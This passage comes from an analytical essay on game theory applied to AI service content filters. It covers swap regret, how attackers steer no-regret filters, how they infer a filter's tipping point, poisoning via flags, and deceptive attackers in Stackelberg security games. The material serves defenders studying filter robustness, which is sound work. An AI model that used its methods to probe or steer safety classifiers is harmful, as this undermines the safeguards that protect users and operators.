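Real scores are noisy, and many learners lower their learning rate over time. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* finds that neither removes the surplus entirely. Under fairly general conditions, an optimizer who never changes strategy earns only a bounded total, but one who keeps alternating can still collect a surplus that grows with the sum of the learning rates, provided the learner stays responsive enough. Planning is also much easier than in general-sum games. In their work on the complexity of steering, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that an optimizer who plays the best action against the learner's current probabilities, without looking ahead, comes within the learner's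 regret of the best possible plan.

For an operator, these surpluses are minor compared with the Stackelberg value. The bigger question is whether the two-action result applies to a filter that handles many kinds of request.

### From one category to a whole filter

If the operator runs a separate allow-or-block learner for each category, each with its own record of past costs, the two-action argument applies to every category and the ceilings add up. Mansour and colleagues prove a general version, in which the attacker, however it coordinates across categories, earns at most the average of the categories' Stackelberg values, weighted by how often each category comes up.

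The classifiers described earlier are instead single models trained on examples of many kinds, and a guarantee about such a model's total regret can be much weaker. Suppose that 500 requests fall in category A, all harmless, and 500 in category B, of which 100 are attacks. Under the penalties from the allow-or-block example, allowing everything adds up to 900 points, and so does blocking everything. A model that allows everything therefore has no regret compared with those two options, even though all 100 attacks get through. A separate learner for B would have let through only about 50. The single model's total regret doesn't reflect the other 50 because its correct decisions on A offset them.

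Blocking only B would have lost 400 points, so a guarantee that also covered this option would rule out that outcome. But a success in one category can still offset a failure in another when regret is totaled. Suppose A now contains 50 attacks and 450 harmless requests, and the model handles every one correctly, which is 450 points better than any fixed choice for A. It could then allow all 500 requests in B, including 95 attacks, and do 450 points worse there than by blocking them, yet have zero total regret. If penalties are the same in both categories, the comparison with blocking everything still limits successful attacks to about 100 in total, but an attacker who cares only about B can concentrate them there.

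A model that can treat categories differently has more than two actions. Two categories give four combinations of allowing and blocking, and 20 categories give over a million. Low regret then no longer guarantees low swap regret, so steering may become possible again, though not for every learner. For example, Hedge run over all the combinations, with losses that add up across categories, behaves exactly like a separate two-action Hedge learner in each category, because the exponential of a sum is a product. A trained classifier has no such separation built in, since an example from one category can change its decisions in another. An operator would have to measure how closely a given model resembles a set of separate learners.

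### How to avoid swap regret, and what it costs

An operator who can't rely on the two-action result could use an algorithm that keeps swap regret low directly. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, showed how to build one by running a copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action. The copy for "restrict", for example, learns what to do in place of restricting. Each round has three steps.

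1. Every copy proposes a set of probabilities for replacing its own action.
2. The algorithm finds a mixture of actions that stays the same when each action gives way to its copy's proposal, and plays that mixture. Such a mixture always exists.
3. Every copy learns the round's payoffs, scaled by the probability with which the algorithm played its action.

Because the mixture stays the same after the replacements, the algorithm's reward is exactly what the copies' proposals would have produced. Each copy has low regret on its own share of play, so no replacement for its action would have done much better. The sum of the copies' regrets bounds the algorithm's swap regret.

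This also explains why a long quiet period loses its effect. A filter that follows past averages weighs 300 rounds of attacks against 540 quiet rounds. The copy for "restrict", however, gives little weight to rounds in which the filter rarely restricted, so it soon learns to block instead.

Algorithms that minimize swap regret learn more slowly. With $N$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, ordinary algorithms need about $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to bring regret per round down to $\varepsilon$, ignoring constant factors. Blum and Mansour's method needs about $N \ln N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to do the same for swap regret. For three actions and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, that is 330 rounds instead of 110. If the operator releases one update a week and each release counts as a round, that takes more than six years instead of about two.

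The gap becomes enormous with many actions, but two 2023 papers narrow it. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) proves that if an algorithm reaches regret $\varepsilon$ after $M$ rounds, another can reach swap regret $\varepsilon + 1/d$ after $M^d$ rounds, for any whole number $d$. The number of actions matters only through $M$, which grows with the logarithm of that number. Peng and Rubinstein independently found a very similar algorithm.

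Because of its exponent, the newer method can need far more rounds than Blum and Mansour's. For the million or so combinations of 20 categories and a target of 0.2, Blum and Mansour's method needs roughly 360 million rounds, while the newer method, with ε set to 0.1 and $d$ to 10, needs about 10<sup>31</sup>. The newer method needs fewer rounds only when the number of actions is vast and a rough guarantee is enough. Both papers prove that when there are very many actions, the number of rounds must rise steeply with precision. Where the problem can be split up, doing so takes far fewer rounds, since separate two-action learners need only about 70 per category to reach a regret of 0.1.

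Keeping swap regret low can also be against a learner's interest. Brown and colleagues show that when two players both avoid swap regret, at least one could do significantly better by committing to its Stackelberg strategy instead. This holds in almost every game without an equilibrium in pure actions.

### Categories that the attacker cannot see

Sometimes the filter has information about a request that the attacker lacks, such as how the operator has grouped accounts by risk. Game theorists model this as a *Bayesian game*, in which a category is drawn at random each round and shown only to the learner. Mansour and colleagues found that in such games, using a separate learner for each category no longer limits the optimizer to the Stackelberg value, even if each learner has no swap regret.

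The three-response game can illustrate this too. Suppose each round is equally likely to be "casual" or "work", and only the filter can tell which. In either category, a successful attack gains the attacker 1 point and loses the operator 1 point. The operator loses 0.1 points by blocking in a casual round and 0.4 by blocking in a work round. Blocking only in casual rounds then has the same average payoffs as "restrict" had before.

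| Attacker's approach over 900 rounds | Points |
|---|---|
| One fixed attack rate, just under 40% | 180 |
| 540 quiet rounds, then 360 attacks | 210 |
| Separate rates of 10% and 40%, if the attacker could see the categories | 225 |

The figure of 210 assumes that each category has its own learner, which follows past averages. The casual learner starts to block after 60 attacks, and the work learner allows attacks until the end. Separate learners keep the attacker below 225, as the general result requires, but not down to 180, because a patient attacker can partly make up for what it can't see.

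To restore the lower limit, Mansour and colleagues introduced *polytope swap regret*. It treats a complete policy, with an action for every category, as a single action that the learner can regret not swapping. If several mixtures of policies could have produced the learner's behaviour, the measure uses the one that gives the lowest regret. Keeping polytope swap regret low is enough to hold the optimizer to the Stackelberg value of the Bayesian game. However, their algorithm's running time grows with the number of complete policies, which is again over a million for 20 categories with two actions each. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) later proved a partial converse, that an optimizer can exploit any algorithm that learns only from its rewards and has high polytope swap regret, as long as no category is negligibly rare.

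Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, introduce *profile swap regret*, a measure that is easier to keep low. It depends only on the average record of which actions the two players took together. They prove that keeping it low is both necessary and sufficient to prevent steering, and they give an algorithm that does so in time polynomial in the size of the game. Against that algorithm, an optimizer's total gain over the Stackelberg value is at most of order $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the game. However, computing a learner's profile swap regret from a finished game is NP-hard, so an operator could run the algorithm but might be unable to audit another filter by the same standard.

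The algorithm also needs the optimizer's action from each round. For learners given only what each of their own actions would have earned, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that polytope swap regret is still the right measure. However, the known methods for keeping this regret low become impractical as the number of categories grows.

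## What the attacker has to know about the update rule

An attacker who wants to play the Stackelberg strategy has to know when the operator would change its response. In the first toy game, the operator switches to the strict filter once attacks make up more than 25% of rounds. An attacker who attacks in 24% of rounds therefore earns about 0.24 points per round in the long run, but one who wrongly estimates the tipping point at 26% and attacks at that rate eventually earns nothing. The tipping point depends on how the operator weighs a blocked user against a successful attack. Outsiders don't normally know this, but the results on steering so far have assumed that the attacker does.

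### Two operators who look the same from outside

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that an optimizer can't always make up for this missing knowledge by watching the learner. In the paper's example, each player has two actions, and the optimizer knows that the learner has one of two payoff tables but not which. The example fits a filter if the attacker chooses between "stay quiet" and "attack" and the operator chooses between "allow" and "block". With the paper's small constant set to 0.1, the payoffs are as follows.

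| Round | Attacker | Strict operator | Balanced operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, allow | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet, block | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Attack, allow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, block | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The strict operator always does better by blocking, so the attacker's best plan is to attack in every round, which earns 0.1 points per round. The balanced operator wants to allow harmless traffic and block attacks. The attacker does best against that operator by attacking in just under half of the rounds, so that the filter keeps allowing traffic and the attacker earns almost 0.5 points per round.

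According to the theorem, for every optimizer algorithm there is a no-regret learner that keeps the optimizer below its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in at least one of the two games. Suppose that the filter always blocks. If the operator is strict, the attacker loses 0.1 points in each quiet round, so they fall short of their Stackelberg value unless they attack in nearly every round. If the operator is balanced, the attacker sees the same decisions and so still attacks in nearly every round. Blocking is the right response to that, so the balanced operator has no regret, and the attacker earns 0.1 per round instead of 0.5.

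For example, an attacker with 10,000 rounds might stay quiet for 100 of them to see whether the filter loosens. It doesn't, and the attacker earns 990 points over the other 9,900 rounds. They would have earned almost 5,000 if they had known the balanced operator's payoffs. The balanced operator gets 9,900 points, while a filter that always allowed traffic would have got 100.

The proof needs one more step, because a filter that always blocks is not a no-regret learner. If the attacker stayed quiet throughout, a balanced operator would incur regret in every round. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the learner track how far the attacker's earnings fall below 0.1 per round and switch to a standard no-regret algorithm once the shortfall passes a limit. They set the limit high enough that this attacker's exploration is unlikely to reach it, but low enough that the learner's regret per round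 still goes to zero. In the example, the attacker falls 10 points short over the 100 quiet rounds. The paper's formula gives a limit of about 316 points, which would take about 3,160 quiet rounds to reach. An attacker who planned to explore for longer would face a different learner with a higher limit.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker's difficulty in this example is learning which operator they face, rather than steering the filter. An attacker who found this out, from a leaked document for instance, could get the Stackelberg value in either game.

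### Exploring first and committing later

The attacker doesn't need to know the operator's exact payoffs. Doubling all of them, or adding the same amount to every response's payoff in quiet rounds, leaves the operator's best responses unchanged. Knowing roughly which attack rates lead to which response is enough. Zhang and colleagues show that an optimizer who can learn this in a vanishing share of the rounds can then commit to one fixed strategy and earn close to the Stackelberg value per round. This approach is called *explore-then-commit*.

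The fixed strategy needs a safety margin, both because the estimate may be slightly wrong and because the operator loses very little by running the wrong filter near the tipping point. Even a no-regret learner can therefore run the wrong filter for a long time. Suppose the first toy game lasts 10,000 rounds and the operator's total regret is at most 100 points. If the attacker attacks in 24% of rounds, the loose filter is better for the operator by only 0.01 points per round, so the operator could run the strict one for the whole game. At 20%, the difference is 0.05 points, so the strict filter can run for at most 2,000 rounds, and the attacker is guaranteed 1,600 points.

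No other fixed rate guarantees more than 1,600, which is 36% below the Stackelberg value of 2,500. With a million rounds and a regret of at most 1,000, the best fixed rate is about 23.4% and the gap shrinks to 12%. In general, the total shortfall is of order $\sqrt{T f(T)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $f(T)$ is the limit on the learner's regret. Zhang and colleagues prove that this order is essentially the best possible.

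In one of two examples of learners whose payoffs an optimizer can discover, the learner has two actions and improves at every step, meaning that each update shifts it towards the action that would have done better against the optimizer's last move. The direction of the shift shows which side of the tipping point that move was on, so the optimizer can find the tipping point by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it.

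The tipping point in the allow-or-block game is 10%, and seven such tests narrow it down to between 9.4% and 10.2%. An optimizer with more than two actions needs one search for each pair of actions, so 20 actions require 190 searches. It is an open problem whether a similar method works for learners with three or more actions, such as a filter that can allow, restrict or block.

The impossibility example also has two actions per player, so two actions alone don't make a filter easy to learn. The difference is that the learner in that proof does not improve at every step. It keeps blocking through quiet rounds, when a balanced operator would gain by loosening the filter.

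The other example is *mirror ascent*, a family of update rules that includes Hedge. If the optimizer knows the exact form of the rule and its step sizes, it can work backwards from each update to the payoffs behind it. Suppose Hedge starts the first toy game with equal probabilities and a learning rate of 1. After one quiet round, the probability of the loose filter rises from 0.5 to 0.562, so that filter must have earned 0.25 points more than the strict one. After an attack in the next round, the probability falls to 0.378, so the strict filter must have earned 0.75 points more. These two rounds are enough to calculate the tipping point, which is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75), or 25%. The learning rate doesn't affect this result as long as it stays constant, because it scales both differences equally.

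An operator could add random noise to its updates to hide its payoffs. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by having the optimizer repeat its moves and average the results. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, so noise slows the optimizer but doesn't stop it. Both methods also require the optimizer to see the learner's exact probabilities in every round, which in practice protects the operator more than noise does.

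### Filters with short and long memories

Brown and colleagues studied the same problem earlier and reached a conclusion more favorable to the optimizer. They start from existing methods that find the Stackelberg strategy by querying the other player's best response to various mixtures of actions. A learner doesn't reach its best response immediately, so the optimizer has to play each mixture until it dominates the experience that the learner acts on. How long this takes depends on how quickly the learner forgets.

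One way to require forgetting is to limit the learner's regret on every stretch of consecutive rounds. The largest regret on any such stretch is called *interval regret*, or adaptive regret:

$$\max_{r \le s}\; \max_a \sum_{t=r}^{s} \bigl( u_t(a) - u_t(a_t) \bigr).$$

The allow–restrict–block filter that followed past averages had no regret over its 900 rounds. But in the last 360 rounds it lost 135 more than always blocking would have, so its interval regret was at least 135. Online gradient descent, a standard algorithm that makes a small correction after each round, keeps interval regret low.

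Brown and colleagues prove that against learners with low interval regret, the number of rounds needed to find a near-optimal Stackelberg strategy grows only polynomially with the number of questions. Against other no-regret learners, it can grow exponentially, because each new mixture may have to outweigh all earlier rounds. If a mixture has to make up 90% of the learner's history, the history grows tenfold with every question. If the first question took ten rounds, seven questions would take ten million. If the learner forgot quickly enough for 100 rounds per question to suffice, seven questions would take 700 rounds.

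The exponential result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, even though it covers learners with no guarantee except low regret. Brown and colleagues assume that regret after any number $t$ of rounds is at most of order $t^c$, for some fixed $c$ below 1. An optimizer can therefore plan to repeat its questions until the learner has to respond to stay within that limit. In the impossibility proof, the learner's limit depends on the optimizer's plan and is always large enough that the learner doesn't have to respond before the plan ends.

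A learner that adapts slowly because it relies on a long history can be hard for an attacker to exploit. Brown and colleagues construct games in which any optimizer needs exponentially many rounds to learn how to earn its Stackelberg value against a particular mean-based learner. The learner has safe actions that do reasonably well against many of the optimizer's moves, and it abandons them only when the optimizer has played almost nothing but a single move. In the same games, the optimizer needs only polynomially many rounds against any learner with low swap regret. Low swap regret therefore limits an attacker to the Stackelberg value but can also make that value easier to reach.

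In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) look for a *local* Stackelberg strategy against a mean-based learner. No small change would improve such a strategy by much, and it is easier to find than a globally optimal one. The average of past play moves more slowly as the game goes on. Raising the share of attacks from 10% to 20% takes 125 attacks in a row after 1,000 rounds, but 12,500 after 100,000 rounds. Their optimizer therefore makes only small changes to the average and watches how the learner reacts.

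The number of rounds this takes grows polynomially with the number of actions but exponentially with the accuracy required. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable against fictitious play. A local optimum can be much worse than the best overall strategy, although the two are equally good in a common class of security games.

A filter with two responses is far simpler than these hard games, which have many actions. If a filter in the first toy game follows past averages, and the attacker stays quiet for 100 rounds and then attacks every round, the filter turns strict after the 34th attack. From that switch, the attacker can work out that the filter's tipping point is an attack rate between 24.8% (33/133) and 25.4% (34/134). The calculation works only because the attacker knows the filter's whole history.

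### Unknown rules and unknown attackers

The attacker may not know the update rule either. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) considers an optimizer that has a list of possible rules, each of which depends only on how often the optimizer played each action in the last $m$ rounds. For each rule, the optimizer works out a sequence of moves that would do well against it. It then tries all the sequences and increasingly chooses those that give the best results.

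With $k$ rules on the list and payoffs between 0 and 1, the optimizer earns at least half of what the best plan against the true rule would earn, minus a loss of order $\sqrt{kmT}$. With five rules ($k = 5$), a memory of four weekly releases ($m = 4$) and a year of play ($T = 52$), that loss is about 32 points before constant factors. Half of the best plan's payoff is at most 26 points, so the bound guarantees nothing over a year. The method also needs a "blank" action that gives both players nothing and clears the learner's memory. Staying quiet doesn't quite meet this requirement, because a strict filter still lowers the operator's payoff in quiet rounds.

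An attacker who knows too little to steer the filter may lose little. Ahmadi and colleagues generated random games and measured how much more the best plan earned against fictitious play than the Stackelberg value. In general-sum games, the average gain was consistently low and stayed fairly flat as the number of actions grew. The gain was larger in zero-sum games, where an optimizer can exploit the predictability of fictitious play. Random payoffs may not resemble a filter's, but the result agrees with the modest gain from steering in the three-response game.

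Operators are uncertain too, since they don't know what each attacker wants. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) study a learner that knows only how likely each of several types of optimizer is, while the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs and algorithm. They show how to compute, in polynomial time, the no-regret algorithm that gives the learner the highest payoff, either on average or against the worst type.

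The algorithm in effect offers each type of optimizer a schedule of play, and switches to an algorithm with low swap regret if the optimizer departs from that schedule. An operator could hardly announce a schedule of attacks it would tolerate. Still, the result shows that a learner can choose its update rule well without having to keep the rule secret.

But secrecy can help if the operator also plans ahead. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) let both players choose algorithms for the whole game and study the resulting equilibria. If one player knows all the payoffs, there is always an equilibrium that gives that player their Stackelberg value. In some games, though, a less informed opponent doesn't reach their own Stackelberg value in any equilibrium. Either the opponent never learns enough, or acting on what they learned would make the informed player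 switch to an algorithm that reveals less. When neither player knows everything, which is closer to a filter's situation, the better-informed player doesn't always do better than the other.

### What an outsider can see of a real filter

In the theory, the optimizer can usually see everything the learner does, but users of an AI service see much less. What they can observe varies by company, but this is the general pattern.

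| What the theory requires | What an outsider can often see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's action | Decisions on their own requests | Scores, thresholds and decisions on other people's requests |
| The time of each update | Announced release dates, or a change in decisions on similar requests | Whether retraining, a new threshold or a new model caused the change |
| The learner's payoffs | Published policies on what the service forbids | How the operator weighs false positives against false negatives |
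| The learner's history | Their own requests and any flags they submitted | Other users' traffic, the labels given to examples and the weight of each example in training |
| The update rule | General descriptions that the company publishes | The training procedure and the tests a new version must pass |

An attacker's biggest obstacle is probably not knowing what other traffic the filter has learned from. If the filter in the calculation with 34 attacks had also learned from an unknown amount of other traffic, it would have switched at a different point, and the attacker could not have used that point to work out the tipping point. Other users' traffic also limits what an attacker can test. An attacker who supplies 1% of the traffic in a category can change the overall share of attacks by at most about one percentage point, so they can find the tipping point only if ordinary traffic already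 comes close to it.

An attacker might also gain information by submitting flags. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an outsider who can send signals to no-regret learners and pay them for their actions can learn their payoffs in a polynomial number of rounds, whatever algorithms they use. An attacker can't pay a filter, but a flag that the operator accepts also changes how good a past decision looks in the training data. How closely this resembles a payment depends on how carefully the operator checks flags.

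The impossibility theorem adds little to these practical obstacles. It is a worst-case result about a learner built around one attacker's plan and designed to behave like a learner with different payoffs. An ordinary filter is not designed this way. Its operator retrains it to make fewer mistakes on recent examples, so its changes tend to reveal which mistakes the operator cares about.

Copying the learner in the proof would also do a lot of harm to most services. That learner can hide its payoffs by blocking everything because the attacker fills nearly every round with attacks. If 95% of the requests in a category on a real service are harmless, a balanced operator who blocks them all is right only 5% of the time. To serve its users, the operator has to loosen the filter, and an attacker can then tell this operator apart from a strict one.

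An allow-or-block filter is closer to the two-action learner that Zhang and colleagues show how to learn, provided that each update moves it in the direction that recent traffic favours. If it is also a no-regret learner, the attacker's payoff can't exceed roughly the Stackelberg value, however much they discover. Finding the filter's tipping point would still be slow, since seven tests would take seven weeks with weekly releases. The search would also fail if other users' traffic or the operator's priorities changed and moved the filter in the meantime.

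## Security games in which the defender learns from attacks

An operator can also learn from its attackers, using past attacks to infer what they want and concentrating its effort there. Researchers have studied this problem in *Stackelberg security games*, which model how to assign scarce guards or patrols. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) report in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that users of scheduling systems built on these games include Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service.

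The defender has fewer guards than targets, so it commits to a randomized schedule that protects each target with some probability. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, but doesn't know where the guards will be on a given day. It then attacks one target and fails if a guard is there.

### One guard and two targets

Gan and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 point if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 points from a successful attack on A but only 1 from B. Each cell lists the attacker's payoff first.

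| | Guard at A | Guard at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack A** | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **Attack B** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the guard is at A with probability $c$ and otherwise at B, the attacker earns $3(1-c)$ on average by attacking A and $c$ by attacking B. These payoffs are equal when $c$ is 75%, which is the defender's best commitment. The attacker then earns 0.75 on average from either target, but the defender loses only 0.25 on average if the attack is on A, compared with 0.75 if it is on B. The defender can ensure that the attacker chooses A by guarding it slightly less than 75% of the time.

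To calculate this commitment, the defender has to know that the attacker values A three times as much as B. If it doesn't, it can try different schedules, see which target the attacker picks, and find the point where the attacker switches targets by repeatedly halving the search range, much as an attacker can with a two-action filter. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) explains that with more targets, the possible schedules divide into regions according to which target the attacker prefers, and the defender has to find the borders. The algorithm in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) picks a random schedule outside the regions it has already mapped, sees which target the attacker chooses, and then tests schedules in various directions from there.

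All of this relies on the attacker choosing honestly.

### How a lie makes the learning worthless

Suppose the attacker acts as if A were worth only 1 point, the same as B. They attack A whenever the guard is there less than half the time, and B whenever the guard is at A more than half the time. The defender concludes that the attacker switches targets at 50% and splits the guard's time evenly between A and B. The attacker then attacks A in every round and earns 1.5 points on average instead of 0.75. The defender's average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

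The attacker loses little by lying. If the defender tests a schedule with the guard at A 62.5% of the time, for example, the attacker has to choose B and earn 0.625 points instead of 1.125. This loses the attacker 0.5 points once, but the lie gains 0.75 in every round after the defender has settled on a schedule. Gan and colleagues leave such losses out of their model because they expect the learning phase to be short compared with what follows.

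An even split is the defender's *maximin strategy*, which gives it the best result it can guarantee whatever the attacker does. The defender could have worked out this strategy from its own losses, without observing any attacks. Gan and colleagues prove that in every security game of this kind, one of the attacker's best lies leads the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy gives every target some protection but none of them full protection, all of the attacker's best lies lead to it. In that case, one best lie is always to act as if the game were zero-sum, with the attacker's gains equal to the defender's losses.

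The attacker can't push the defender any further than this. If they pretended to value B more than A, the guard would spend most of the time at B. The defender would then prefer an attack on B, the better-protected target, and could bring it about by moving a little protection to A. An attacker who kept up the pretense would have to attack B and would earn less than 0.5.

In *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, Nguyen and Xu (2019) prove much the same theorem and call the tactic *imitative deception*. In their example, one guard protects three targets. If the attacker behaves honestly, the defender guards each target a third of the time. If the attacker instead pretends that its payoffs on the first two targets are the opposite of the defender's, the defender guards only those two and leaves the third unguarded. Attacking the third target then raises the attacker's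 payoff from 1/3 to 1 and lowers the defender's from 1/3 to 0.

Nguyen and Xu also show that an attacker whose interests are exactly opposed to the defender's gains nothing by lying. The theorem depends on the structure of security games and does not hold for Stackelberg games in general, where the attacker's best lie may not lead the defender to play maximin. Their simulations limited how far the attacker could misrepresent each payoff and at how many targets. The attacker still gained significantly and left the defender worse off, and gained more when allowed to lie about more targets.

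### Deciding in advance what to do with the lesson

The defender loses in the two-target game because it always plays whatever looks best given what it has learned. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender instead commit in advance to a *policy*, a rule for what to play in response to each thing it might learn. The attacker knows the policy and chooses its behavior accordingly.

Suppose the defender knows that the attacker either values A three times as much as B or values them equally. If the defender concludes that the attacker prefers A, it plays the usual 75–25 split. If it concludes that the attacker values them equally, it guards A 50% of the time and B 49%, leaving the guard idle for the remaining 1%. An attacker who really values the targets equally would then attack B, so one who prefers A must also attack B to keep up the pretense. That earns the liar 0.51, less than the 0.75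 it would earn by being honest. The table gives the defender's average loss per attack when the attacker does whatever earns it the most.

| What the attacker wants | Defender plays the learned optimum | Defender commits to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A three times as much as B | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A and B equally | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The defender gives up 0.01 against one kind of attacker to save 0.25 against the other. It has to apply the adjustment selectively, because if it also took 1% of protection away from B in the 75–25 split, an honest attacker would switch to B and the defender would lose 0.76, more than it loses by being fooled.

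To compare policies, Gan and colleagues shift all payoffs so that none is negative, then divide the defender's payoff by what it would have got from an honest attacker of the same kind. The lowest ratio across all kinds of attacker is the policy's *efficiency*. After adding 1 to the defender's payoffs in the example, the efficiency is 67% for playing the learned optimum and 98% for the policy. Comparing worst-case losses would be less useful because good and bad policies would look alike, since no policy can beat maximin against an attacker whose payoffs really are the exact opposite of the defender's.

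Their algorithm for finding the most efficient policy needs a finite list of possible attackers. It sets a target efficiency and goes through the list, starting with the attackers who would be least harmful if honest. For each one, it chooses enough protection to meet the target and to stop anyone earlier on the list from gaining by imitating that attacker. If this fails, no policy can reach the target, so the algorithm tries a lower one. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of guards, targets and attackers on the list, and the resulting policy makes honesty the best choice for every attacker. The same problem is NP-hard in Stackelberg games generally.

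When the defender can't list the possible attackers, Gan and colleagues suggest keeping the learned schedule but randomizing which of the attacker's equally good targets the defender nudges them towards. This doesn't affect an honest attacker's payoff, since those targets are equally good for them, but it can lower a liar's. In the two-target game, the liar's payoff falls only from 1.5 to 1, which is still more than honesty earns, and the defender still loses 0.5.

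How much a defender needs to account for lies depends on which attackers are plausible. When Gan and colleagues generated lists of attackers at random, the defender lost very little by ignoring lies. When they added a zero-sum attacker, who wants to do the defender as much harm as possible, to each list, the loss became large because the other attackers could now imitate that one. The best policy recovered much of the loss, sometimes nearly all of it, and the randomized version usually fell between the best policy and ignoring lies. A defender of a public service could hardly rule out a zero-sum attacker.

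The defender can also treat each attack as uncertain evidence about who the attacker is. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) simulated games of two or three rounds in which the defender updated its beliefs about the attacker by Bayes' rule. Attackers lied most when the defender was initially unsure who they were, and less when there were nearly enough guards for every target. A defender who assumed that attacks were honest lost significantly, but one who allowed for lies lost much less.

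### One liar among many attackers

So far there has been only one attacker, who controls everything the defender sees. In wildlife protection, one of the main applications, rangers find snares from many poachers and usually can't tell whose they are. They often fit a single model to all of them. The standard choice is *quantal response*, in which attackers choose better targets more often but not always. If $u_i$ is the attacker's expected payoff from target $i$, the probability of an attack there is

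$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\lambda u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\lambda u_j)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how carefully attackers choose. When $\lambda$ is zero, they pick targets at random, and when it is very high, they almost always pick the best one. The formula is the same as the Hedge rule's, but it uses expected payoffs instead of past totals.

An attacker can gain by seeming careless. *Decoding the Imitation Security Game* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two targets, in which an attacker who strikes at random raises their own average payoff from 1 to 4.5 and lowers the defender's from 10 to −9.5. The defender responds by moving its guard to a target that a rational attacker would have little interest in, but where a successful attack would be disastrous.

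Nguyen, Sinha and He (2020), in *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, asked whether this still works if the liar makes only some of the attacks. The defender fits λ to everyone's attacks and then chooses its schedule. The fitted λ makes the model's average payoff for attackers match the average in the data, so a liar can lower λ by attacking low-payoff targets.

In the two-target game with payoffs of 3 and 1, an attacker who supplies a fifth of the data can change the defender's model a lot but the guard's schedule only slightly. Suppose the defender collects data while splitting the guard's time evenly. Honest attackers have a λ of 5, which means that over 99% of their attacks are on A, and one rational attacker makes 20% of all attacks. If the rational attacker also chooses A, the defender fits a λ of about 5.2 and then guards A 66% of the time. If the rational attacker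 chooses B instead, the fitted λ drops to about 1.4 and the defender guards A 63% of the time. This raises the attacker's payoff from attacking A afterwards from 1.03 to 1.11.

The effect was larger in Nguyen, Sinha and He's simulations with 40 targets. The defender tried five schedules and saw 50 honest attacks against each, plus the liar's. Averaged over more than 3,000 games, lying significantly raised the rational attacker's payoff and significantly lowered the defender's, and both effects grew with the liar's share of attacks. The liar also did better when the honest attackers were more careless, because their choices then had less influence on the fitted model.

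Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021) develop a defence in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*. They prove that as the honest attackers' true λ rises, the fitted λ produced by the best lie never falls. The defender can therefore work backwards from the fitted λ to a range of possible true values, then choose the schedule with the best worst-case result across that range, while also allowing for a fully rational attacker in proportion to the liar's share of attacks.

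In simulations, the defender's performance fell rapidly as the liar's share of attacks grew, but this correction made the decline much slower. Against a defender using the correction, the liar's payoff also fell as their share rose, because the defender prepared more for a rational attacker. But the method assumes that the defender knows this share and that the liar expects an unsuspecting defender. An operator who couldn't tell which accounts belonged together would struggle to estimate the share.

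### Who leads, and how speed decides it

In a security game, the defender leads by committing to a schedule, and the attacker responds. In the no-regret results, the attacker in effect leads, because the learner keeps adapting to the attacker. A defender who learns from attacks starts out in the learner's position. A deceptive attacker exploits this by committing to act like a different type of attacker before the defender commits to a schedule.

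Suppose the attacker in the two-target game could openly commit to attacking A in just under half of rounds and B in the rest. The defender would do best to guard B in every round, so the attacker would earn almost 1.5 per round and the defender would lose almost 0.5, the same payoffs as when the attacker lies. Committing to a policy helps the defender because it makes the defender the leader again, this time before any learning takes place.

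Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that which side leads can also depend on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past that version, so the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, spammers do best by choosing emails that will have moved the filter in their favour by the end of the week, so they lead. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, including a large enough difference in speed, play approaches the Stackelberg outcome in which the slower side leads.

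Following can be better than leading. It is never worse in a zero-sum game, and Zrnic and colleagues find ordinary learning problems where both sides prefer the people being classified to lead. One is a linear regression in which people shift their data to get a higher predicted score. If the true effect has size 1 and people can shift their data by up to 2 units, their average gain is 0.5 when they lead and 0.4 when the model does. The operator's error from manipulation is also lower when people lead, at 0.25 instead of 0.4. People manipulate less when they lead because they know that heavy manipulation would make the model give less weight to the data they can change.

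In the first toy game, with its loose and strict filters, the attacker has no such reason to hold back in a way that benefits the operator. The operator loses about 0.25 per round whichever side leads, but the loss comes from false positives when the operator leads and from successful attacks when the attacker leads. These outcomes are about equally bad for the operator, but people harmed by the attacks might not consider them equal.

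An operator who updates the filter weekly may also lead against some attackers and follow others. An attacker who tries a new jailbreak every hour is responding to the current version of the filter, so the operator leads. The operator follows when an attacker spends months shaping the filter's training data, if that attacker supplies enough of it to affect the filter.

### Reviewers as guards

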